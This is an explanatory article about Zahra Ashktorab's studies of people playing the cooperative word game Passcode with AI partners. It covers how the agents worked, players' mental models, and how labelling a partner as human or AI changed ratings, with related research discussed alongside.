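# Zahra Ashktorab's studies of people and AI partners in a cooperative word game

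## The word game and its AI players

Zahra Ashktorab is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. She received her doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2017 and works at IBM Research, where she studies how AI systems influence what people do. She later turned to language models. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) looked at how people might direct one model to grade another's writing.

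Between 2019 and 2021, Ashktorab and colleagues, most of them at IBM, ran three studies of people playing a cooperative word game called Passcode with an AI partner. One player gives one-word hints about a secret word, and the other tries to guess it.

Katy Gero, then at Columbia University, was first author of the earliest of the three studies, *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, presented in 2020 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) studied how players think the AI works and what makes their understanding more or less accurate. They watched 11 people play in a laboratory and then had 89 play online. Ashktorab was first author of the other two studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting*, presented in 2020 at the CSCW conference on cooperative work, collected 164 players' ratings of their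 partner and compared players who believed the partner was human with those who believed it was an AI. In *Effects of Communication Directionality and AI Agent Differences in Human-AI Interaction*, presented at CHI in 2021, Ashktorab, Dugan and colleagues (2021) studied 199 players to see whether such ratings depend on which partner gives the hints and which AI is playing. The online players in all three studies came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

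The IBM group behind the word game made games regularly. Dugan and Ashktorab (2019) explained in a conference talk, *The intersection of AI and HCI*, that games teach newcomers about AI and let researchers watch how people deal with AI systems. In another of the group's games, "Be the Bot", the player takes the part of a chatbot. The researchers studied whether this built empathy with such systems and changed how players treated chatbots afterwards.

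### A round of Passcode

The team demonstrated Passcode to the public at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. *Passcode*, by Gero, Ruis and colleagues, describes the demonstration and gives an example of how a round starts. The giver, who knows the target word, offers the hint "toast". The guesser has to answer before getting another hint, and tries "bread". If that is the target, both players win. If it isn't, the giver offers another one-word hint, and they continue until the guesser finds the word or runs out of guesses, in which case both players lose. The first study allowed ten guesses in the laboratory and five online.

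The game is difficult because the players can communicate so little. The giver knows the target word but may not say it, and cannot see what the guesser associates with each hint. Researchers call this a game with partially observable information, meaning that each player sees only part of the situation. Since each hint is a single word, it works only if the guesser takes it in the sense the giver intended. The shared goal helps a little, because neither player has any reason to bluff. The guesser can assume that every hint is meant to help and consider why the giver chose that word over others.

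Suppose the target in the example had been "wedding". The giver says "toast", thinking of raised glasses, and the guesser answers "bread". From this wrong guess, the giver learns that the guesser is thinking about food. A good giver would now steer the guesser away from food, perhaps with "bride". A good guesser, hearing "bride" after "bread" failed, would reinterpret "toast" as a speech. Each player guesses what the other is thinking and revises that guess after a single word. This appealed to the researchers, who wanted to study the beliefs people form about an AI and needed a task in which those beliefs affect the result.

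Other research groups use the board game Codenames for similar purposes, but in Codenames players see a whole board of words, and a single clue can point to several of them at once. In both games, players need some idea of how their partner thinks, and so do programs. *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper, describes how the best Codenames programs had worked up to then. They use word embeddings, which assign each word a position in a mathematical space so that related words are close together. The clue-giving program picks the clue that would work best with a guesser that has exactly the same embedding, so it plays well to the extent that its partner matches this assumption. A human partner, or a program with a different embedding, may interpret the clue quite differently.

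### How the team built the two agents

The IBM team built an AI agent for each of Passcode's two roles, a giver that produces hints and a guesser that responds to them. The 2019 demonstration called the AI WordBot in either role. The CHI 2020 paper uses the name only for the giver, and the measurements of WordBot's behaviour below are of the giver. Gero and colleagues warn that the AI guesser behaves somewhat differently.

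Both agents are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts. They were first trained on human word associations, a stage called pre-training because it gives the network some general competence before it practises the task itself. The data came from a collection that Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber (2004) published for psychologists in *The University of South Florida Free Association, Rhyme, and Word Fragment Norms*. More than 6,000 people had each looked at a series of words and written down the first related word that came to mind. Someone who saw "book" might write "read". The collection holds nearly three-quarters of a million responses to 5,019 words, about 150 for each, which is enough to separate associations many people share from one person's oddities. This suits a program that must pick hints a stranger will understand.

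The agents also had access to ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that stores commonsense facts as links between concepts. A link might record that an oven is used for baking or that a wheel is part of a car. In Gero and colleagues' diagram of WordBot, information from the graph enters the network as input, along with the current state of the game. The associations from pre-training are already encoded in the network's parameters.

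The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on the outcome, and adjusts itself so that rewarded actions become more likely. In a guessing game, the obvious thing to reward is a correct guess. Pre-training can teach a network what people tend to say when they see a word, but the network has to practice the game to learn which of those words make useful hints.

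The team tested the game with 113 Mechanical Turk workers before the NeurIPS demonstration to check that the agents could play successfully with people. Conference visitors could then play in a browser and compare their record with those of other attendees. The team also planned to collect word associations from the games and use them to build better agents. When one player says "toast" and the other answers "bread", for example, they produce a word association like those Nelson and colleagues had collected on paper. A year later, Ashktorab, Dugan and colleagues (2020), in *The Design and Development of Games with a Purpose for AI Systems*, described two games designed to collect training data, "Guess the Word" and "Fool the AI". Researchers usually get such data by paying people to do dull, repetitive labelling, whereas a "game with a purpose" produces it while people play something they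 might enjoy.

WordBot predates today's large language models and was playing in public three years before ChatGPT was released. Unlike a chatbot, it produces only single words, so players couldn't ask it to explain a hint or try another approach. Researchers who want an AI for a word game now usually start with a model already trained on an enormous quantity of text. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which pits language models against one another in Codenames, simply gives them the rules in English. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) still follows the same order as WordBot, with general training first and then practice for reward. It uses reinforcement learning to train a single language model both to give clues and to guess in Codenames, but this model has learned far more than WordBot had before the practice starts.

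### How WordBot behaved in play

To compare players' beliefs about WordBot with how it actually worked, Gero and colleagues needed an accurate description of the system. They call this kind of deliberate, expert-built description a conceptual model. They based theirs on WordBot's design and on analyses of games it had played. They sorted the results under three headings: the agent's behavior over one or more games, its knowledge of various subjects, and the characteristics of its individual hints.

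WordBot has no memory across games, so it does not adjust its hints based on earlier rounds. Within a round, it rarely responds to wrong guesses and has no explicit strategy for ordering its hints. In the "wedding" example, the giver learned something from "bread" and chose the next hint accordingly. WordBot would most likely have chosen its next hint without regard to the guess, so a player who reads its second hint as a comment on the first guess is usually mistaken. It is better to treat the hints as separate associations with the target and look for a word that fits them all.

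The quality of WordBot's hints varies considerably by topic. It has no information about popular culture, which was absent from its training data. About 35% of its hints for places were bad, compared with 11% for food and cooking. A guesser might reasonably trust a hint about soup and be wary of one about a city, but would first have to discover that hint quality depends on the topic.

Of the single hints, 29% were synonyms of the target and 11% were antonyms. If the two categories do not overlap, the other 60% had some looser connection with the target. WordBot probably gives antonyms because it learned from people's word associations, and many people answer "cold" when asked for the first word that "hot" brings to mind. These hints can look like mistakes to someone expecting only similar words. WordBot also draws on different senses of a word. For the target "bat", one hint might concern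 caves and the next baseball. Both are fair, but a guesser who expects each hint to narrow down the last will find the pair confusing.

Gero and colleagues report that WordBot gave a hint not highly related to the target in only 4% of games, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If 11% of hints about food are bad, and bad hints fall at random, close to three in ten food games with three hints would contain at least one bad hint, even though food was a fairly strong subject for WordBot. Presumably "bad" and "not highly related" reflect different standards, or the counts come from different sets of words. The contrast between places and food is probably more reliable than any of these percentages alone.

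WordBot's hints for the target word "paris" best illustrate the gap between its design and its behaviour. ConceptNet, the knowledge graph it uses, records that Paris is the capital of France, that it has cafes and boulevards, and that the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are there. Someone who knew how the team had built WordBot could therefore expect hints like "france" or "eiffel". Instead, WordBot gave "city", "usa" and "plant". The first applies to thousands of other places, the second points to the wrong continent, and the third seems unrelated. Gero and colleagues conclude that WordBot "appears to have very poor knowledge of Paris", despite the information in its knowledge base.

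The strange hints "usa" and "plant" may come from real entries in the graph, since Texas has a town called Paris and *Paris* is also a genus of woodland plants. This is a guess, and even if it is right, the hints would not help the person trying to find the word. But it suggests that the network goes wrong in choosing which facts to use, perhaps because it never learned in training that nearly everyone uses the name to mean the French capital.

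Gero and colleagues conclude that, in general, forming an accurate conceptual model requires analysing what a system does as well as understanding the technology. The 35% figure for places is better evidence for this than the "paris" hints, since any system sometimes performs badly. Knowing the design does help explain some of WordBot's behaviour. The gap in popular culture follows directly from the training data, and an agent whose inputs are a knowledge base and the current game has no obvious way to remember earlier rounds. But the design doesn't show that WordBot would do three times worse on places than on food. Only the record of play shows that, and it also shows that WordBot seldom used wrong guesses, although they were presumably available to it as part of the state of the game.

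## What players believe about how the AI works

Players have no record of WordBot's past games, so they must work out how it behaves from the hints alone. Psychologists and designers call a person's picture of how a system behaves a mental model. Gero and colleagues draw on Donald Norman, who studied human error and observed that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people value them more for being useful than for being accurate. For example, many people turn a thermostat far up to warm a cold room faster. This makes no difference on most heating systems, but the room gets warm anyway, so nothing corrects the mistake. Ileana Greca and Marco Moreira, writing about science teaching, found that even students who learn the correct model don't end up with a perfect copy of it, and that their first ideas are hard to change.

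Gero and colleagues propose that the three headings they used to describe WordBot fit anyone's model of an AI system, whether expert or beginner. The headings are global behaviour (how the system acts over one or more games), knowledge distribution (what it knows about different subjects) and local behaviour (what its individual outputs are like). A player can be right about one and wrong about another. For example, someone might realise that WordBot is weak on places and still believe that it reacts to every wrong guess.

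All three parts describe what the system does, so a player who had never heard of neural networks could still have an excellent model of WordBot. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, calls this kind of model functional and distinguishes it from a structural model, which describes how a system works inside. The review describes the distinction as a classic one in the field.

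### Thinking aloud

The first study brought 11 people from IBM into a laboratory, alone or in pairs. Their average age was 22, and 64% had some exposure to coding. Each person or pair played five games as the giver and five as the guesser, with the AI in the other role, and talked throughout about their own strategy and the AI's. Everyone played the same target words in the same order. The researchers labelled every remark relevant to their research questions, and interviewed the players afterwards. There were 100 labelled remarks, so each percentage is also a count. The percentages add up to 102, presumably because one or two remarks fitted more than one theme.

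The most common theme, in 18% of remarks, was surprise at an unexpected move and the distress or distrust that followed. One player who got the hints "chill" and "hectic" admitted being confused. Players looked for a pattern in the hints or guesses of a single game in 16% of remarks and talked about synonyms and antonyms in 15%. Another 14% concerned what the AI knew. One player considered a hint about smell for nail polish but doubted the AI would know that nail polish smells. Players also wondered how much the AI remembered and how much weight to give each hint (12%), and how to redirect it when it went off track (10%). In 7% of remarks, they wanted an explanation.

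Players explicitly took the AI's point of view in 2% of the remarks. In one of these, a player complained that nobody would offer "give" as a hint for "marriage", and another replied that a bot might. That is low for a game that depends on working out what a partner is thinking, but the figure includes only what people said out loud, and puzzled players probably talk more than comfortable ones. With about nine remarks per participant, one talkative pair could also change a theme's share by several percentage points.

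Players disagreed about who was at fault when a hint made no sense. Some were slow to blame the AI, even when reviewing a game in which its hints had clearly been useless. They found justifications for the strange moves, and some felt stupid for not understanding them. Others blamed the AI at once and were slow to consider that they had misread it, although some of the puzzling hints, such as antonyms, made sense in retrospect. Either habit can keep players from correcting a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Those who excuse it may never notice that WordBot has little information about Paris, while those who blame it may never notice that it gives antonyms.

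These moments often led players to change their minds once they saw the target word. Gero and colleagues conclude that people tend to revise their mental models when they see an anomaly. They do not show that the revised model is usually better. To test that, they needed a way to compare players' beliefs with WordBot's actual behaviour.

### Winners and losers online

For the second study, the researchers used the themes from the laboratory to write a survey. After they removed anyone who plainly wasn't trying, such as people who typed "word" as every guess, 89 Mechanical Turk workers remained. These workers played only as guessers, for either five or ten rounds, and then answered questions about how they thought WordBot worked. The target words came from two lists balanced for difficulty and topic, and their order was random for each player.

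They then divided the players into "winners", who had won at least the median number of games, and "losers", who had won fewer. The table gives each group's average answer, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement. The scale appears to run from 1 to 7, which would make 4 neutral. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

| Belief about WordBot | Winners | Losers | p-value | Actual behaviour |
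|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts hints to guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | .02 | Rarely |
| Remembers past games | 3.6 | 4.4 | .01 | Never |
| Knows about popular culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | .16 | Knows nothing |
| Knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | .09 | Limited knowledge |
| Knows about food | 4.4 | 4.8 | .26 | Decent knowledge |
| Gives many synonyms | 5.0 | 5.1 | .62 | 29% of hints |
| Gives many antonyms | 3.5 | 4.6 | .01 | 11% of hints |

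Losers were more likely to believe that WordBot adjusted its hints to their guesses and remembered earlier games, both of which are essentially false. They also thought it gave more antonyms. Gero and colleagues conclude that winners understood the AI better and that losers overestimated it.

Winners and losers did not differ significantly on any of the three questions about knowledge. Gero and colleagues suggest that players had not seen enough of WordBot to judge. The clear differences were in beliefs about memory, adjustment and antonyms, although *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) cites the experiment as showing that poor players overestimated the AI's "knowledge capabilities". Neither group seems to have noticed how much worse WordBot was on places than on food. Winners rated its knowledge of the two subjects 4.2 and 4.4, and losers rated both 4.8.

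Playing ten rounds instead of five made no significant difference to any answer. But if about half the players did each, a study of this size would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is fairly large. Some of the beliefs are also hard to correct by playing longer. For example, a player who sees each target word once has no obvious way to find out whether WordBot remembers earlier games.

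### How far the comparison can be trusted

If the seven questions were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one "significant" difference by luck at the usual threshold of .05. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about .007. None of the reported values clearly meets it, although a value printed as .01 could be slightly under .007 before rounding. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of making even one, and all three differences just pass it at their printed values. The researchers also compared the same answers between players of five and ten rounds, so they ran more than seven tests. The differences are suggestive, and a second sample would be more informative than any correction.

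A more awkward problem is that losers gave higher average answers than winners to all seven questions. Some people agree with almost any survey statement, especially when they are hurrying, and hurried players may also lose more often. On the questions about memory and adjustment, lower agreement was more accurate, so a generally sceptical player would look well informed. The food question might have separated scepticism from understanding, because WordBot was fairly good in that area, but the two groups' answers to it did not differ significantly.

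*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) points out that Gero and colleagues relied on what players said, and argues that researchers can also learn about players' beliefs from how they play. In Passcode, the sequence of guesses might show whether a player took the second hint as a correction or as a separate clue, regardless of how the player later answered a survey.

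Even if the differences are real, they do not show that understanding WordBot helps people win. The researchers could decide how many rounds people played, but not who won, and they measured beliefs only after the games. Accurate beliefs may well help, since they keep a guesser from misreading the next hint as a reply. But losing could also produce the mistaken beliefs, because a player who keeps failing may suspect that the AI is doing something clever. One laboratory player worried about this, saying it would feel bad to be "totally missing" a pattern.

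Losers also saw more hints, so their belief that WordBot gave many antonyms may partly reflect their experience. Someone who lost five games would have seen 25 hints, including nearly three antonyms on average, while someone who won five games on the second hint would have seen ten hints and about one antonym. Quick winners had fewer chances to see what WordBot did after a wrong guess, so their near-neutral average of 3.9 on that question may mean that they didn't know.

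Skill or effort could also explain both the wins and the beliefs. Gero and colleagues found that age, education, being a native English speaker, and familiarity with word games, machine learning or coding made no difference to how often people won. This makes education or technical knowledge alone a less likely explanation. But familiarity with word games is a poor measure of skill at them, and nobody measured how carefully people paid attention.

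### Evidence from other games

Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022), in *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*, tracked how players' beliefs about an AI formed. Ten pairs of students who knew little or nothing about AI played iNNk, a drawing game in which one player sketches a secret word and the other tries to guess it before a neural network does. Each pair played three matches of at least six rounds, and the researchers interviewed them after every match.

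Some pairs started from what they already knew about computers, such as databases and pattern recognition, and others from what they saw in the game. Pairs also differed in whether they built on earlier ideas. One pair decided that the network looked at a drawing's overall shape, tried ways of disrupting that shape, and found that it failed on upside-down drawings. Another pair kept changing theories, thinking first that the network recognised basic shapes, then that it used the centre of the canvas, and then that it could predict what they were drawing. The network failed on their upside-down drawings too, until they lost a round and one of them wondered whether it had learned. By the end they believed that it had learned their strategy.

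After a loss, that pair came to believe the AI was learning, much as the losing Passcode players believed WordBot had memory. This is only one pair, in a competitive game, and the researchers had asked players to give up strategies they believed were working, which may have encouraged new theories. But in this case the loss clearly came before the belief. The idea that losing led players to credit the AI with more ability therefore deserves at least as much weight in explaining the Passcode result as the idea that better beliefs led to wins.

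Like Gero and colleagues, Villareale and colleagues found that players tended to change their minds after failures. The pair that ended up believing that the network was learning produced 11 ideas about it, while another pair produced four, which were more specific about how the network interpreted drawings. This may help explain why extra rounds of Passcode did not lead to better answers. Playing more gives people more chances to revise their beliefs, but the revisions don't necessarily make those beliefs more accurate. Villareale and colleagues did not score the accuracy of their players' beliefs, but they suggest using the three-part model to do so.

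To find out whether more accurate beliefs improve play, researchers would have to give accurate information to some players and not to others. Some evidence comes from outside word games. Villareale and colleagues describe an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which a 15-minute tutorial gave people a more accurate understanding of a music recommender. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people with a more detailed understanding of how an AI performed were more likely to rely on it in general. This finding calls for caution because relying on an AI more often helps only when its advice is good.

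*Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust* (Parakh, Bowers and Feigh, 2025) proposes an experiment with a military command game. The player divides five aircraft between attack and defence, with advice from two AI agents and 30 seconds for each decision. Half the players would also see how confident each agent is. The researchers would build a conceptual model of the agents by testing them extensively, as Gero and colleagues did, and question players about the same three parts after every round. They had not yet run the experiment, so the paper has no findings. Questioning players after every round would show whether a belief appeared before or after a defeat, which a single survey at the end cannot do.

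An AI can also affect how well people understand one another. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cooperative Games*, Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2024) watched 54 people in ten groups play Codenames with a language-model assistant that helped the clue-givers. The assistant helped players come up with ideas and narrow them down. But it interfered with the team's mental model, the shared understanding that lets teammates anticipate each other, and weakened their social connections. One likely reason is that guessers normally interpret a clue by thinking about the person who gave it, and knowing that person well is less useful if the clue came from the assistant. These findings come from observation and group interviews, so they are better evidence of how players experienced the assistant than of how much it changed their understanding of one another.

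## How people judge a partner they believe to be human or AI

A Passcode player who cannot see or hear a partner knows only the partner's words and how the researchers have described the partner. In the 2020 CSCW study, Ashktorab's team examined the effect of that description on 164 players, who believed their partner was either a human or an AI.

Players who thought their partner was human found it more likeable, intelligent and creative than players who thought it was an AI did. They also felt more rapport and described the partner in more positive words. But Ashktorab's team found no difference in how often the two groups won or how many turns they needed.

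The abstract does not list trust among the ratings, and a player could like a partner while doubting its hints. The team also showed players various levels of confidence, but the abstract gives no result for this.

### What a label can isolate

A label experiment keeps the partner's behaviour the same and changes only what participants believe about it. If players instead compared a real person with a real AI, they might prefer the person because the person gave better hints. Suppose the target is "wedding" and the hint is "toast". A guesser who thinks a person sent the hint may admire the double meaning, while one who thinks a program sent it may put it down to luck. If labels are assigned at random, a difference in average ratings too large to be due to chance must come from the label.

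This comparison works only if the partners behind the two labels behave alike. Win rates and game lengths in the CSCW study were similar, which suggests that the partners were about equally skilled, as they would be if the same program played under both labels. But equally skilled partners can still differ in style, and one that gave more inventive hints might deserve a higher rating for creativity.

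Participants also have to believe the label. If a fifth of each group ignored it, the measured gap would be about a fifth smaller than the true effect of believing it. The researchers would also need a third group, told nothing about the partner, to determine whether the labels led players to rate the AI lower or the supposed human higher.

### The gap in ratings

In most other experiments, people also think less of a partner they take for a machine. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. It included only studies in which the human and artificial partners had the same role and performed equally well, though they could differ in voice and appearance. It measured each difference in how people responded to the two kinds of partner in standard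 deviations, which are based on how much individual people's scores vary.

People rated artificial partners 0.35 standard deviations lower than human ones on likeability across 28 studies, and 0.46 lower on competence, which includes intelligence, across 23 studies. Both differences are small to medium. If the CSCW study had 82 people per label, it had about a 60% chance of detecting a likeability gap of 0.35. The effect in Passcode may therefore have been larger than average, or the team may have been a little lucky to find it.

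The gap varied greatly between studies. In the four that used games, artificial partners scored 0.83 lower on likeability, while in the 11 where both partners looked the same, the difference was 0.06 and not significant. Passcode is a game, which suggests a large gap, but its players exchange single words and presumably saw no difference in appearance, which suggests a small one. Zhou and colleagues tested these factors one at a time, so their results don't show which matters more in a game like Passcode. The agent may matter too, since Ashktorab and colleagues found in 2021 that both ratings and results differed between AI agents.

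There is much less evidence on rapport. Only three studies in the meta-analysis measured it separately, and their combined estimate does not rule out a large advantage for either kind of partner. A broader category that also includes empathy and responsiveness showed no significant difference. Zhou and colleagues did not include creativity among the 23 types of response they analysed, so the meta-analysis does not test the CSCW result on creativity.

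*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) tested something close to rapport more directly. In two experiments, 492 people had online text conversations based on the "Fast Friends Procedure", a method for building a relationship quickly. The partner's replies had been written in advance, some by people and some by a language model. This let the researchers separate the effect of the replies from the effect of labelling the partner as human or AI.

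In emotionally engaging conversations, people felt closer to an AI labeled "human" than to real human partners, apparently because the AI disclosed more about itself. When it was labeled "AI", they felt less close, though some closeness still developed. Kleinert suggests that they were less motivated to engage. If motivation also fell in Passcode, it did not detectably affect the results.

None of the studies in the meta-analysis used generative AI, which can be hard to recognise without a label. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), 142 people played a cooperative description game with another person or with GPT-5. Some of the GPT-5 partners had instructions to use analogies, keep descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. Of the players paired with these partners, 59% believed their partner was human, compared with 12% of those paired with the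 ordinary version and 84% of those paired with a person.

Human partners scored better than the humanlike AI on every question in the closing survey. Some of that gap may reflect how the partners behaved, but some may come from the 41% of players who did not believe the humanlike AI was a person. Comparing only players who believed their partner was human would help separate these effects, although those players might also have had the more convincing partners.

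### Why equal results are weaker evidence

The CSCW study gives better evidence that the label changed opinions than that it left performance unchanged. With 82 people per label, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations and is less likely to detect a smaller one. If each player contributed one win or loss and about half won, the win rates would have to differ by roughly 22 percentage points for the study to have that 80% chance. Several games per player would make the comparison more sensitive, but the study could still miss a modest effect on winning.

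The meta-analysis offers firmer evidence. Across 23 studies, people's task performance with human and AI partners differed by an average of 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12), so a large average effect is unlikely, at least when the two partners perform equally well. Zhou and colleagues also found no significant difference in how much people said they trusted their partner, although they found only weak evidence that this trust was equal. People may therefore like an AI partner less without relying on it less.

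To show that two groups perform alike, researchers must decide how large a difference would matter and then test whether the data rule out a difference that large. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) did this with 236 people in a public-goods game. Each group had three people and one bot, which the researchers labelled as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it and 1.5 tokens to the group in total.

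Contributions averaged an estimated 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3.8 tokens lower to 3.0 higher. Mutzner and colleagues had set five tokens as the smallest difference that would matter, although they did not register this limit in advance. The whole interval lay within the limit, so they could conclude that the contributions were equivalent by that standard. Five tokens is about 0.24 standard deviations. The CSCW study had 82 people per label, so its 90% confidence interval would have extended about 0.26 standard deviations in each direction even if the two averages had been identical. It was therefore slightly too small to pass this test.

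People contributed more after rounds in which the rest of the group had given more, whatever the bot's label. But players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had given. Whether the bot always gave everything or always gave nothing made no significant difference to what people contributed. Players may have barely noticed a bot that never contributed, which would help explain why its label had no effect. In Passcode, every hint comes from one partner, so there is much more opportunity for a label to affect how people respond.

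Players in the public-goods game also rated their teammates' trustworthiness and fairness similarly under both labels. Two of the three teammates were human in either case, so this does not contradict the CSCW ratings, which were of a single partner. About 19% of participants doubted that the group was as described, but excluding them did not change the main result.

### Changing the partner as well as the label

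*Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025) uses a word game closer to Passcode. Two players each write a word at the same time, see what the other wrote, and try again until their words match. They cannot reuse earlier words and have at most 16 rounds. In one game, a person began with "sunshine" and the AI with "cellar". Each then moved toward the other's word, the person with "stairs" and the AI with "rays". They both wrote "door" in the seventh round.

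The researchers had 20 people play with both human partners and GPT-4o, and labelled each kind of partner correctly in some games and falsely in others. This can show whether people respond to the partner's behaviour, the label, or both.

| Actual partner | Label | Average rounds | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 6.8 | 76% |
| Human | AI | 6.0 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Human | 8.3 | 67% |
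| GPT-4o | AI | 8.5 | 75% |

Players took about two rounds longer to agree with GPT-4o than with another person, a significant difference. Whether the partner was labeled human or AI had no significant effect. People also chose words less closely related to their partner's previous word when the partner was GPT-4o, regardless of the label. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed the AI choosing words closer to theirs and let it adapt to them instead of adapting to it. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may also have had a different vocabulary from the players.

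This fits the CSCW finding that the label did not change results, but it is weak evidence that labels never do. With only 20 people, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect, and its tests treated games as independent even though each person played many. The players also rated their connection with each partner, but the main results cover only how they chose words and what strategy they thought the partner used. The experiment therefore does not test whether a human label makes a partner more likeable. A version of Passcode with the same four combinations and far more players could test both opinions and results.

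### When an AI sounds unsure

The CSCW study's confidence levels also raise the question of whether how sure a partner seems affects how people respond to it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), using a puzzle that divides information much as Passcode does. A person sees the target pattern and describes a piece. An AI sees 24 pieces, some similar, and has to work out which one the person means. The person cannot see which piece the AI picks.

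The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and asked how confident the AI sounded and whether they would accept the move. Each participant saw one of five versions. The first showed the AI's original message, and the second showed a message that also described the chosen piece precisely. The third and fourth included this description and added hedges, or expressions of doubt, to some of the moves. The fifth showed the original message and the AI's board.

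| What participants saw | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| Precise description | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, hedges based on the AI's own doubt | 57 | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, visible board | 83 | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. A precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without making the AI sound less confident. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves cut acceptance by another 21 points, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them. A working system could not do this because it would not know which of its moves were wrong.

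Poelitz and colleagues therefore also tried having the AI hedge when its own estimates were spread over several pieces. The AI sounded about as unsure as before, but people made poorer decisions. Compared with a description alone, these hedges led people to reject a few more wrong moves and many more correct ones. About 36% of the moves in the material were correct. At that rate, people would choose correctly on about 56 of 100 moves with the description alone and about 54 with these hedges.

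Getting a useful confidence level out of a model is difficult. Over a larger set of moves, GPT-4.1's average confidence, measured from its internal probabilities, was 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its average confidence came close to its accuracy. But those estimates separated correct from wrong moves only moderately well, and on the harder moves in the human study they did no better than chance.

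Participants judged recordings and did not rate how much they liked the AI, so these results concern whether people accept its moves. Players in a live game also see how their partner's moves turn out. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. A Passcode guesser who has just lost on two poor hints might well ignore a high confidence score on the third. For WordBot, a simple warning about its weak subjects, such as places, might be more useful than a general tone of doubt.

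## How the AI's role and the choice of agent change the result

In the 2021 CHI study, Ashktorab and colleagues examined whether people's opinion of a partner depends on the partner's role. They varied the partner label, the AI agent and the direction of communication, meaning which partner leads and which responds. In Passcode, the giver leads by giving information and the guesser responds by interpreting it. The 199 participants rated their partner on rapport, intelligence and likeability.

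Ratings and game outcomes both differed significantly across agents, directions of communication and labels. Earlier studies had found a bias against AI partners, and Ashktorab and colleagues found that this bias varied with the direction and the agent.

### Three agents and two roles

Alessandro Silacci, who attended the conference talk, described the design in a 2021 report by PETLab, a research group at the University of Lausanne. He calls the game "Guess the Word", but it has the same two roles as Passcode. Players lost if they had not found the word after ten hints. Ashktorab's team built three agents, called A, B and C.

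Agent A was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. It learned from word embeddings, from WordNet (a large database of words and their relationships), and from the same kind of word-association data as WordBot. Agent B used the same data but was trained by reinforcement learning, with AI agents playing the game against one another.

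Agent C chose words by forward association strength, the share of people who answer with a particular word when shown another. Suppose 60 of 150 people shown "toast" wrote "bread". The strength from "toast" to "bread" would then be 0.4. When giving hints, the agent looks for a word likely to make people think of the target, and when guessing, it presumably looks for the word that the hint most often brings to mind. These are different searches through the same data, so an agent could easily be better at one than the other.

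The researchers assigned each participant to one agent and told them their partner was either a human or an AI. They also asked whether participants felt they were playing with a person or a machine, which helps check whether people believed what they had been told.

According to PETLab, participants mostly rated the AI lower on all three qualities when it was the giver, especially if they thought it was an AI. But when Agent A was the guesser, participants tended to find it more intelligent if they believed it was an AI.

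Players also chose hints differently depending on what they thought their partner was. One tactic was to follow a hint with its opposite. The label can therefore affect the outcome as well as the ratings, because the AI guesser follows the same rules under both labels but receives different hints. The label has less chance to affect the outcome when the AI gives the hints, since the player can respond only with guesses. The CSCW study had found no difference in results between labels, but an overall comparison could hide an effect confined to one role or one agent.

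In a hypothetical example, players rate an AI giver 5 out of 7 when they think it is human and 4 when they think it is an AI, but rate an AI guesser 5 either way. Believing the partner is an AI lowers the rating by 1 point when the AI gives hints and by 0 when it guesses. The average drop is 0.5, which describes neither role. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of the label depends on the AI's role. If players had instead rated the guesser 1 point higher when they thought it was an AI, the average would have been zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that labels didn't matter.

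### Who gets the blame for a bad round

One possible reason for the harsher ratings of AI givers is that players can recognise a bad hint more easily than a bad guess. Once guessers learn the target, they can compare each hint with it. If the target was "paris" and a hint was "plant", the giver looks incompetent. A human giver who offers "toast" for "wedding" and gets the guess "bread" has less reason to complain, because the hint was ambiguous and the guess was sensible. The giver may even feel responsible for the wrong guess.

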